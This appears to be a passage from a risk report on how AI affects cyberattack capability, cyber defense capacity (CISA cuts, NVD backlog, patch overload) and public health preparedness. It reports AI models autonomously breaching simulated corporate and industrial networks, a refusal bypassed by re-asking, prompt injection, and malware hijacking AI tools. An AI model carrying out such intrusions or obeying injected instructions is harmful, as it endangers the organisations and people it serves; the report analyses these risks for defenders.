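AISI measures the pace of progress with a separate set of shorter tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a tight limit on computing, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, which implies almost a threefold increase in a year. Its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months implies nearly a sixfold increase. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and in May AISI could not tell whether they were a one-time jump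 or the start of a faster trend.

The direction is more certain than the rate. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and results on software tasks from METR, a research nonprofit, imply 4.2 months. But only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests had become too easy to measure the limit of its ability.

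Cheaper models reach similar cyber capabilities a few months later. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined models that anyone can download and run. The best, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A full-length run on a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, which made similar progress. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 but made less progress. The DeepSeek model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again.

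If a seven-month lag also applied to Mythos Preview, downloadable models would match its April performance by November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. Even so, a defense plan based on what criminals can use today may be out of date within months.

### A stronger network with nobody watching

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The corporate, management and research parts of the network are separate, administrators use a dedicated machine for their most sensitive work, and automated software protects individual computers. The builders did not deliberately include a route to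 a successful attack. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), the two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 of its runs. With only 12 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 74%, but even that would be more than enough for an attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. The FortiGate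 attacker had failed at this kind of improvisation.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most informative of the three models because it also faced a weaker defense. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it nearly completed the whole attack on that weaker network, "The Last Ones". It made no successful attack on Zero Energy, which has stronger defenses. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in other ways too, including that only one has a planned attack sequence, which is 32 steps long. Still, the results fit the idea that better defenses raise the capability needed for a successful attack. They also suggest that AI can make up the difference quickly, since about eight months passed between the first completed attack on "The Last Ones" and the results on Zero Energy.

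The Zero Energy results were also all or nothing, as in a contest function with a high exponent $m$. If real networks behave the same way, a moderate decline in a good defense could raise an attacker's chance of success from almost zero to near certainty, with little warning.

A *hardened target* is a system with basic weaknesses fixed and working monitoring and response. Zero Energy doesn't meet this definition, although news reports call it "hardened", because it had no security team and neither people nor AI responded to the attack. Zorz lists other ways the test favored the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards were off, AISI had disabled one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onward. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Real networks usually have more defensive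 tools than Zero Energy, particularly in the cloud, but they also have old equipment and careless users, which make attacks easier.

Another test of GPT-6 Astra helps distinguish the effect of well-built systems from that of active defenders. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in every simulated network attack, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in every task that involved finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. In evasion, it scored 52%, compared with 51%. If evasion measures how well an attack escapes notice, as the name suggests, GPT-6 Astra improved at breaking in but barely at hiding. The evasion score needn't contradict AISI's result, since an attacker has little reason to hide on a network where no one responds to alarms. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

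### Adding a defender

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tested active defense more directly. They ran an AI attacker on a network, then repeated the attack with an AI defender that could fix weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. On two test networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the share of "flags" (hidden files that prove a successful break-in) the attacker captured fell from 100% to 0%. In a military intelligence scenario, the number of compromised machines fell from 16 to 0.

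The defender did less well in a scenario modeled on a company's network. The attacker progressed a third as fast and compromised 45% fewer machines, about 6 of the 13 instead of 11. Slowing an intruder can be very valuable if a human team is ready to respond, but otherwise it only delays the damage.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tried a smaller model as the defender in the company scenario. It noticed the attacker ten times faster than the larger model had and removed some malicious software that the larger one had left. But it didn't replace the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of its own systems. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender, which is a good reason not to judge a security team by detection speed alone.

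The same small model was a surprisingly good defender elsewhere. It captured no flags when attacking the simpler test networks, but when defending them it did as well as the larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and finished its initial repairs sooner. It also matched the larger model in the military scenario, where protections were already strong. Defending a well-prepared network may therefore take much less capability than attacking it, but this advantage can disappear when the network is in poor shape and the defender has to exercise judgment.

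These results should be treated with some caution. The complete successes come from three scenarios, and those on the two test networks used the most effective of several defensive strategies. Attacks on those networks also lasted only an hour, so the results don't show whether the defense would hold against a week-long attack. The most centralized strategy gave one AI agent full control over every machine. Many companies would hesitate to do this because a mistaken or compromised defender could shut down the business. Most of the paper's authors work for Alias Robotics, a cybersecurity company, or CYBER RANGES, which sells the simulated networks. Some of the scenarios are not public, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work.

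Still, the effect was large. An attacker that captured every flag on an unattended network captured none when a competent defender was present. AISI has said it plans to add active defenses to its own tests.

### Exploiting flaws and repairing them

AI might make up for weak defenses by repairing flaws as quickly as it exploits them. Heldt, Turk and colleagues tested AI agents on both tasks in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026). They used five pieces of software whose flaws had no published solutions, so that the models could not recall an answer. A repair earned full credit only if the software still worked afterward.

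Repair scored higher than attack in two of the five cases and lower in the other three. Repair's largest lead was 0.50 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, while attack's largest was 0.60 to 0.08. Repair scored zero in two cases. Because the tasks have different scoring rules, these gaps are not differences in the chance of success. Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well, so the split between two and three is weak evidence about software in general.

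They also tested three AI systems on 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory, with these results:

| AI model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs. If that pattern were general, each new model would help attackers more than defenders, even when both had access to it. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-5.3-Codex's slightly better results in repair than in attack could be due to chance. In separate tests on cryptographic software, repairs succeeded more often than attacks in both environments. The balance between attack and repair seems to depend on the kind of flaw as well as the model.

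A repair can also stop the original attack but leave the system open to another. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 intervals in which a defender had stopped the original attack, and in 92 of them (18%) another attack worked. Some of those intervals fell in the middle of a repair, so this isn't the failure rate of finished patches. But a manager who closes a case as soon as the known attack stops working will sometimes close it too early.

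AI can help defenders who have the staff to use it. In a two-week project, AISI used several leading models to search a test copy of its own research platform for security problems. It fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. AISI had engineers and security specialists ready to act on the findings. The owners of the FortiGate devices had a simpler problem, which was weak passwords. No automatic patch would have solved it, because the software was working as designed.

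### Attacks outside the laboratory

Reports of AI-assisted attacks have increased quickly. The database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 ones. The database grades 146 of its 289 entries since 2023 as confirmed, but only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers. It counts published reports, so part of the rise may come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI.

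Most of the attack methods are familiar. When AI companies' own models broke into real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, most used basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Criminals appear to be doing much the same. In November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, many of them by people running ready-made hacking software on cheap downloadable models. The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved was new, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. As in the FortiGate campaign, but on a larger scale, attackers of ordinary skill are getting further because so many basic weaknesses remain.

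### Attacks on essential services

Attacks on power, water and similar services matter most for catastrophic risk, because people can die when those services fail. On August 19, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned of a campaign against industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and monitor processes in energy, water and agriculture. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that unidentified hackers were searching the internet for exposed controllers and using AI to write attack software that they disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies called this an active threat that could damage equipment and cause safety incidents, but they described only reconnaissance and preparation, with no disruption to equipment so far.

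Switzerland has gone further and officially acknowledged successful break-ins. In November, *ИИ добрался до критической инфраструктуры. Швейцария впервые официально признала успешные взломы* (Antipov, 2026), a report in Russian, described AI-assisted intrusions into Swiss critical infrastructure that caused no serious disruption. This is the strongest of these cases in that the attackers got in, although the American warning is stronger in that it concerns equipment that directly controls physical processes. A case in which AI-assisted attackers entered a control system and interrupted a service on which lives depend would be much more alarming than either.

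The technical obstacles to attacking industrial systems with AI are shrinking. Within about a month, AI went from never completing AISI's simulated industrial range to completing it in 3 of 10 attempts. By October, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) was reporting further research consistent with this trend. NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. But a simulated plant has no operators who can switch to manual control, and attackers seeking serious physical harm may still need the kind of specialist knowledge that Stuxnet's developers gathered through espionage.

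None of these attacks came close to even California's threshold for a catastrophe. If the FortiGate attacker had locked the files behind all 600 devices, losses would have had to average about $1.7 million per device to meet the law's $1 billion criterion for property damage. Such losses are possible at a large company, but the attacker was choosing victims for how easy they were to breach rather than for their wealth, and the law counts damage only if it comes from a single incident.

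An attack could more plausibly reach that scale through a supplier that many organizations share. AWS found clusters of compromised FortiGate devices that appeared to belong either to large organizations or to managed service providers, which run networks for many clients. An intruder who takes over such a provider may be able to reach its clients too, including any hospitals and water companies, even if those clients use strong passwords.

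## Are cyber defenses getting weaker?

The attacks on FortiGate devices and industrial controllers show that many defenses are weak, but not that they used to be stronger. A management page that was open to the internet in 2026 may have been open since the device was installed. Of the measures of cyber defense that cover more than one date, some have improved and others have worsened. The best-documented decline is in staffing at one American agency, and it is hard to say how much this has reduced protection.

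### The cuts at CISA

CISA, the agency behind the red-team exercise, helps federal agencies and the operators of power grids, water systems and other essential services protect their networks. Nearly 1,000 of its employees, almost a third of the workforce, quit or lost their jobs after the Trump administration took office in January 2025, as Greig reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (2026). The administration had asked Congress to cut $495 million from the agency's budget, and Congress settled on about $300 million, according to McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*

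The administration's hostility toward CISA goes back to the 2020 election, when the agency's first director publicly said the vote had been secure and President Trump fired him. Republicans also objected to the agency's work against election misinformation, and a 2025 presidential memorandum associated the agency with government censorship. McKay finds no evidence that CISA overstepped its role.

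In late August 2026, CISA stopped offering six kinds of free security assessment to operators of essential services. The assessments helped companies examine their suppliers, security controls and readiness for ransomware, and CISA offered no replacement, according to Healey (2026), in *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments*. The agency called the assessments redundant, while *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns about workload. Tatyana Bolton, who heads an industry coalition on the security of industrial equipment, told Geller that "severe budget cuts have forced CISA into a corner". Users lost little if the assessments duplicated something else, but they lost a service they needed if the agency just had too few people.

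Staff numbers don't measure how much protection an agency provides. An agency that loses a third of its staff might lose very little protection if those people did duplicate work, or much more than a third if they were the only ones who knew how to do something. David Stern, who left CISA, had been the driving force behind a program that warns organizations about ransomware. A better measure of the effect of his departure would be how many organizations still get a warning in time to act.

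State and local officials and industry leaders told a senator that CISA had become less responsive, but this evidence is anecdotal. In August 2026 several Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to study how the cuts had affected CISA's work. They acknowledged in their letter that little was known about these effects or about how the agency had replaced the lost knowledge. The GAO confirmed that it had received the request and was deciding whether to take it on.

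A broader score from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0 also fell. The group tracks how far the government has carried out a set of cyber policy recommendations, and it found that about 13% of earlier progress had been undone. According to Nextgov/FCW's *US cyber policy goals have regressed during Trump 2.0 in 'unprecedented setback'* (2025), this was the first major reversal since the group began. The score counts policies, so it too gives little direct evidence of how many attacks succeed.

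CISA has begun to rebuild. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that about 250 new employees were waiting for security clearances in September, and that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had promised to refill about 600 jobs. Mullin said CISA had about half the staff it needed. In October the agency adopted a strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). By November it had a new nominee for director, after the previous nominee withdrew.

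Six hundred hires would replace about 60% of the people who left, though not their experience. But the administration's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate nearly 900 more positions, more than it has promised to fill. Greig puts the proposed cut at over $700 million, while McKay, citing the Congressional Research Service, gives a budget $386 million below the 2025 level. The two figures may use different starting points. *Resilience Without Capacity* (Humpal, Noyes and Valentine, 2026) argues that the national cyber strategy depends on capabilities the government is cutting. Private companies could supply some of those capabilities, but mostly to customers who can pay.

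### Shared information and old systems

Defenders also depend on public information about software flaws. A reported flaw receives a public identification number, called a CVE. Analysts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, then publish the flaw's severity and the affected product versions in the National Vulnerability Database. Security tools use these details to help defenders decide what to fix first.

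The analysts generally kept up until February 2024, when their contract lapsed and work almost stopped. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that NIST signed a new contract in May and announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September. Meeting that deadline required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but a fully trained team doing nothing else could have processed only about 5,300. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. The evaluation also reports that NIST had no strategic plan for the database.

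The number of flaws NIST processed had at first fallen, but by then it was rising and NIST was still overloaded. NIST (2026) reports that it processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Submissions had risen 263% since 2020, and in early 2026 they were almost a third higher again. The inspector general projects more than 60,000 submissions for 2026, so processing flaws at the 2025 rate would leave at least 18,000 unprocessed. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," a NIST computer scientist said in April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

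That month NIST stopped trying to analyze every flaw. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to use and those in critical software, and it moved backlogged flaws published before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". This is sensible triage, but it shortened the official queue without anyone analyzing the flaws removed from it. Triage also doesn't guarantee speed. The inspector general checked 226 flaws that attackers were already exploiting and found that NIST had taken more than one weekday to process 34% of them.

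Part of the failure came from a limitation in NIST's system rather than from volume. In May 2024, CISA began separately publishing almost the same analysis, which could have served as a backup for the database. NIST did not use it for ten months, until March 2025, because its system could not show that another agency had done the work.

Companies also share warnings about attacks with one another and the government. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits when they do. Congress let the law expire at the end of September 2025 and revived it that November, initially for less than three months. A lapse like this can reduce defensive capacity even if no one loses a job, but the warnings that companies decided not to send are hard to count. However, CISA was finalizing a rule on reporting cyber incidents and setting up a new body to coordinate with industry,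 according to Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*.

Local services have fewer alternatives when federal help shrinks. James Lewis, a longtime cyber policy expert, told McKay about meeting the association of water utilities in one of the largest US states two years earlier. Many of its members had about a dozen employees, one of whom handled cybersecurity in their spare time. Lewis said the association was "helpless back then", before the cuts. The cuts took outside help away from utilities that were already weak and least able to do without it.

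Outdated computer systems are a problem outside the United States too. In January 2025 Britain's National Audit Office reported that independent assessors had examined 58 critical government computer systems and found significant gaps in their security. It also found that the government did not know how vulnerable at least 228 outdated systems were to attack, and that one in three government cybersecurity jobs was vacant or held by temporary staff. A single audit doesn't show a trend. But an old system tends to become easier to attack even if its owner changes nothing, because its maker eventually stops issuing patches while researchers and attackers keep finding flaws.

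### More flaws than anyone can fix

Organizations are also falling behind on patching. In Verizon's 2026 annual study of data breaches, organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

These numbers don't necessarily mean that anyone worked less. A company that fixes 38 of 100 flaws one year and 39 of 150 the next has fixed one more flaw, but the share it fixed has fallen from 38% to 26%. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren't Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) quotes Verizon's explanation that there are often too many vulnerabilities and not enough time. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point* (2026) reports that exploited flaws now start 31% of breaches.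 For the first time in 19 editions of Verizon's breach report, they have overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in.

The data come from 2025, before the large jump in AI hacking ability the following spring, so the slowdown had other causes as well. One may be that patching has a speed limit as long as people must review each flaw, approve the change and wait for a suitable time to install it. Qualys' *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) highlights this idea and recommends automated repair. Qualys sells products for managing vulnerabilities, so it has a financial interest in this recommendation. Still, if the limit is real, hiring more people to follow the same procedure won't help much.

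AI adds to the load because it speeds up finding flaws more than the rest of the work. Someone still has to confirm that each reported flaw is real, judge its severity, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing and install it on every affected machine. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a British government project that used AI to search public code. The AI usage cost £13,000 and produced 407 findings, or about £32 each. The paper warns that AI agents produce possible findings far faster than people can validate them. If checking each finding took a specialist half a day, checking all 407 would take one person about 41 working weeks.

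False or exaggerated reports make the problem worse. When AISI searched its own research platform for weaknesses, the easiest method to set up was asking an AI to read the source code. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that this method ended up taking the most human time. The AI labeled many minor or unexploitable problems "high" or "critical", and only the most experienced engineers could tell which ones were serious.

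Receiving more reports of flaws can lead a defender to fix fewer of them. Suppose a team can check 20 reports a week. It used to receive 15, of which five described real flaws, and it confirmed all five. Now AI tools send another 100 reports a week, ten of them real. If the team picks 20 of the 115 at random, it will confirm only two or three real flaws on average, although the reports contain three times as many as before. Better filtering can reverse this decline. One of the British teams had a series of AI agents challenge each finding before a person looked at it.

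Meanwhile, attackers are exploiting flaws sooner. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) writes that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed exploitation has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years, while organizations take an average of 243 days to patch. That average is hard to reconcile with Verizon's median of 43 days, though a few very slow repairs can raise an average far above the median. By either figure, defenders take weeks or months to patch flaws that attackers may exploit within hours.

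Healey expects a return to the early 2000s, when self-spreading programs used the same few flaws to infect computers everywhere. One of them, SQL Slammer, scanned more than 90% of the internet in under ten minutes in 2003, and the investment bank where Healey worked disconnected itself for a week. By one estimate, such programs caused over $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars. Defenses were inadequate then too, and software makers eventually responded. Microsoft, for example, stopped developing new Windows features for two months to retrain its staff in security.

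### When patching causes the outage

Patching faster can shorten a long queue, but patches sometimes break things. Suppose each patch has a 0.2% chance of disrupting an important system. A company that installs 50 in a month has about a 10% chance of at least one disruption. With 500 patches, the chance is about 63%, and if rushed testing doubles the risk per patch, it rises to about 87%. Such volumes are no longer unusual. The Record reported that Microsoft's monthly release for September 2026 covered nearly 1,000 bugs.

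Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for longer than at any time in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that month that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the agency's effort to patch flaws that AI had found. No official publicly traced any of the other outages to patching.

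The five large failures in one week are therefore weak evidence that patch overload is causing widespread outages. Some such clusters will occur by chance. The NSA outage matters more than its share of the disruption because the agency helps defend others and had warned infrastructure operators about AI-assisted attacks three months earlier. An outage there can leave others with less help when they have the most to patch.

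Delaying a patch can also do harm. In October the FBI removed an Accenture contractor after a missed security patch led to a breach, according to a Nextgov/FCW headline. A security manager has to weigh the risk of patching too late against the risk of installing a bad patch, and a longer queue of patches makes both mistakes more likely. Extra test equipment, or the ability to undo a bad patch quickly, lets the manager patch faster without taking on as much risk.

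### How adopting AI can weaken a defender

AI may make up for missing staff, as many organizations hope, but it can also take away skills that defenders will need later. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, advises defenders to preserve human expertise as they automate, and to avoid relying on AI too heavily or centralizing it too much. AISI's reliance on its most experienced engineers suggests why that expertise matters. People usually acquire it by doing simpler work first, which managers would most naturally hand to AI. The loss of skill might not show for years, because the experienced staff would still be there. This effect is plausible but has not been measured.

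Dependence on a few AI models is another risk. Copies of the same model can all miss the same flaw, and they can all become unavailable at once. Healey points to 2026, when the federal government briefly shut down two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company that had built its defenses around one of them would have lost part of its protection without any attack or technical failure. Healey also notes that countries without leading AI companies may have to rely on American or Chinese ones for their security, which would leave them dependent on political decisions they cannot control.

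AI tools can also give intruders a new way in. A useful security or office assistant has access to files, accounts and other software, so whoever controls it can use that access. An attacker can take control through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in text that the AI will read. Attackers have also started to use AI tools they find on a victim's machine. Kutscher describes a password-stealing program, QUIETVAULT, that looks for such tools and gives them prewritten instructions to search for configuration files.

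The British code review found a similar weakness in ordinary, non-AI automation. An outsider could hide code in a comment on a public software project, and the automated system that handled the comment would run it. The outsider could then potentially steal the system's passwords and approve changes to the software. An AI assistant that reads messages from strangers and can act on them creates the same kind of opening, and attackers can phrase the hidden instruction in far more ways.

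The largest known case is the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in late October 2026. *The Record* reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to *Futurism*'s account of Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, held fake job interviews and hijacked one of the company's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in *The Jerusalem Post* that the AI tool was the only new element and that the attackers could have done the rest without AI.

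If Segal is right, the victim's use of AI reduced the capability the thieves needed, even if they had no AI of their own. But the case doesn't show by how much. State-backed hackers had stolen huge sums from cryptocurrency companies before such tools existed, and a group willing to stage job interviews might have found another way in. The amount stolen was more than six times the dollar figure in California's definition of a catastrophe. However, people planned the theft, so it falls outside that law's category for cyberattacks by a model acting on its own. The money also came from one company, and the theft interrupted no service that lives depend on.

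### Evidence of stronger defenses

There is also good evidence that defenses have improved over roughly the past decade. In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, Healey and Jain (2025) collected long-running statistics from security companies and sorted them by threat, vulnerability and consequence. They looked for agreement between sources, since any one company's data reflect its own customers. The table gives some of their indicators and a recent one from Kutscher.

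| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time before a victim detects an intruder | over 400 days (2011) | about 12 days (2025 article) | Healey and Jain |
| Scanned applications free of the most common serious web flaws | 32% (2020) | 52% (2025) | Healey and Jain |
| Median time to fix serious flaws found in paid security tests | 112 days (2017) | 37 days (2024) | Healey and Jain |
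| Share of test findings that were serious | 20% | 11% | Healey and Jain |
| Intrusions that the victim discovered first, without an outside warning | 43% (2024) | 52% (2025) | Kutscher |

The fall in detection time is the most impressive improvement, because several companies' data show a large drop and it persists when we exclude ransomware attacks, which attackers announce to their victims. Kutscher reports that the median rose slightly in 2025, from 11 days to 14. Mandiant (2026) attributes this mainly to stealthy intruders who hide in devices at the edge of a network, where security software often cannot run. The rise may reflect a change in the mix of attackers more than a loss of skill among defenders. The median for espionage and for North Korean agents posing as remote workers was 122 days.

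The shorter repair times and Verizon's figures can both be accurate because they cover different groups and periods. The repair times come from companies that pay for security tests and probably care more about security than the average organization. Those companies improved over seven years, whereas Verizon's figures show a decline over one year.

Other statistics can be read as either good or bad news. Healey and Jain count it as a good sign that attackers now exploit new flaws within five days of disclosure, down from 63 days in 2018, because quick patching may have forced them to hurry. A year later, Healey treated an even shorter gap as a serious danger. The gap alone doesn't show whether attackers are under pressure or better equipped.

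Defenders can get faster and still fall behind if attackers speed up more. Criminals who break into a network often hand access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. Kutscher found that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The better security team in CISA's exercise isolated infected machines in 2 to 20 minutes. That would usually have been fast enough to stop the handover in 2022 but not in 2025, though it might still have prevented the damage that follows.

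AI-assisted reviews are the clearest evidence that AI is already helping defenders. The nine British government organizations fixed all the critical weaknesses they found and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407 findings. At AISI, a model found, for less than £150, a five-step attack that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. In the same exercise, a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the AI's activity, and a more advanced one flagged some of it.

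Both projects had expert staff and help from specialist agencies, and the prices don't include their time. The government teams also worked only on code that departments had already prepared for publication, which was probably in better condition than the old, closed systems that worried the National Audit Office. A second phase will also cover closed code. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* likewise argues that AI could transform American cyber defense but will not do so automatically.

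Defenses have improved, but the harm from cyberattacks has not yet fallen. Healey and Jain report that the median loss from a security incident has grown about fifteenfold since 2008, and nearly eightfold relative to a company's revenue. Ransomware is a partial exception. Total payments fell by 35% in 2024, and in the latest Verizon study almost 70% of victims refused to pay, although ransomware's share of all breaches rose from 44% to 48%. One explanation for the larger losses is that companies depend more on their computers, so a break-in costs more even if it is harder to achieve. Another, suggested by Healey and Jain, is that stronger defenses drive out weak attackers and leave the most capable ones.

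### Which defenders are weaker?

Large, wealthy companies probably have stronger defenses than they used to. According to data that Healey and Jain cite, companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue are about a third less likely to suffer an incident than in 2008, while small businesses are twice as likely. AI may widen this gap. Healey expects its benefits to go mainly to organizations with large security budgets and to customers of the big technology platforms, which can build AI protection into their services.

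Small organizations that run their own equipment are most clearly worse off, because attackers' tools have improved faster than their defenses and some have also lost free government help. The public institutions that support them have a mixed record. CISA has less capacity than in 2024, but how much less protection it provides is unknown. The vulnerability database does more work than ever but covers a smaller share of new flaws. British government departments have repaired weaknesses in their public code, but there is no comparable evidence that their oldest systems are safer.

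The trend is mostly unknown for the services whose failure could kill people. Industrial controllers, hospital equipment and satellites often fall outside the protection that large technology companies provide, and Healey and Jain had not yet analyzed individual sectors or industrial equipment. They also found no solid data on how many people cyber incidents have killed. National averages cannot show whether a particular water utility has become easier to attack since 2020, perhaps because its equipment is older and CISA no longer visits, or harder, perhaps because a supplier has closed its remote login.

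## How does weaker public health capacity change biological risk?

Public health agencies, laboratories and hospitals face natural outbreaks every year, and they would respond to a deliberate one with mostly the same staff and equipment. If these institutions weaken, the risk from both kinds of outbreak rises, regardless of how much AI adds to the risk of a deliberate one.

### Four stages of defense

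Prevention reduces the chance that an outbreak starts and the number of people who can catch the disease. Vaccination is the main form of prevention for known diseases. Prevention of deliberate misuse also includes laboratory security and checks on who can buy sensitive materials.

Early detection gives health agencies more time to respond. If cases double every four days, an agency that notices an outbreak two weeks late faces about 11 times as many cases. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared reported COVID-19 cases with modeled estimates of all infections. Countries together recorded only about 2.7% of infections in the 100 days after their first reported case, and only 5.3% through the end of 2021.

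Response slows the spread and saves lives by isolating and treating patients, tracing their contacts, and vaccinating people if a vaccine exists.

Recovery includes restoring ordinary care and catching up on missed vaccinations. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at deaths above the normal level in 59 countries, excluding officially reported COVID-19 deaths. These deaths added about 10% to normal mortality in the typical emerging economy in 2020 and 2021, but stayed near zero in advanced economies. They attribute the difference to disrupted care and strained health systems. Some of these deaths were probably from undiagnosed COVID-19, so 10% likely overstates the effect of disrupted care alone.

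### Diphtheria in the former Soviet Union

Diphtheria is a bacterial disease that vaccination can prevent. The Soviet Union began vaccinating all children against it in 1958, and by the mid-1970s the disease was about as rare there as in the United States. It returned in the 1990s, causing the largest diphtheria epidemic in industrialized countries in three decades. These figures come from *Diphtheria in the former Soviet Union* (Vitek and Wharton, 1998).

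| Year | Reported cases | State of the defense |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 198 | Five full-strength doses by school entry, then a booster |
| 1984 | 1,609 | Doctors may give fewer, weaker doses (from 1980) |
| 1989 | 839 | No booster at school entry (from 1986) |
| 1991 | 3,126 | The Soviet Union breaks up |
| 1993 | 19,462 | Russia orders vaccination of all adults |
| 1995 | 50,412 | Mass vaccination campaigns across the region |
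| 1996 | 20,215 | Routine childhood coverage above 90% in most of the countries |

Between 1990 and early 1998, the successor states reported more than 140,000 cases and more than 4,000 deaths. Russia had about three quarters of the cases and two thirds of the deaths.

The defense had started to weaken a decade before the country collapsed. Health authorities changed the vaccination schedule and lengthened the list of conditions that excused a child from vaccination. Diseases such as diphtheria had become rare, so parents had less reason to fear them, and an anti-vaccination movement got favorable press coverage as distrust in government grew. For most of the 1980s, no more than 70% of infants received the basic course of vaccine.

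The success of vaccination had also made adults more vulnerable to diphtheria. Before vaccines, most city children caught the disease, usually mildly, and became immune. Later generations relied on vaccine protection, which fades, and adults received no routine boosters. Russians born between the early 1940s and late 1950s were the least protected, because diphtheria was already declining when they were children but the vaccination program had not yet reached all of them. People in their forties accounted for 45% of Russia's diphtheria deaths in 1993.

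The Soviet breakup then made matters worse. Russia was the only successor state that made the vaccine, and childhood vaccination fell sharply in Central Asia and the Caucasus as supplies and money ran short. Refugees and returning Russians carried the disease across the new borders.

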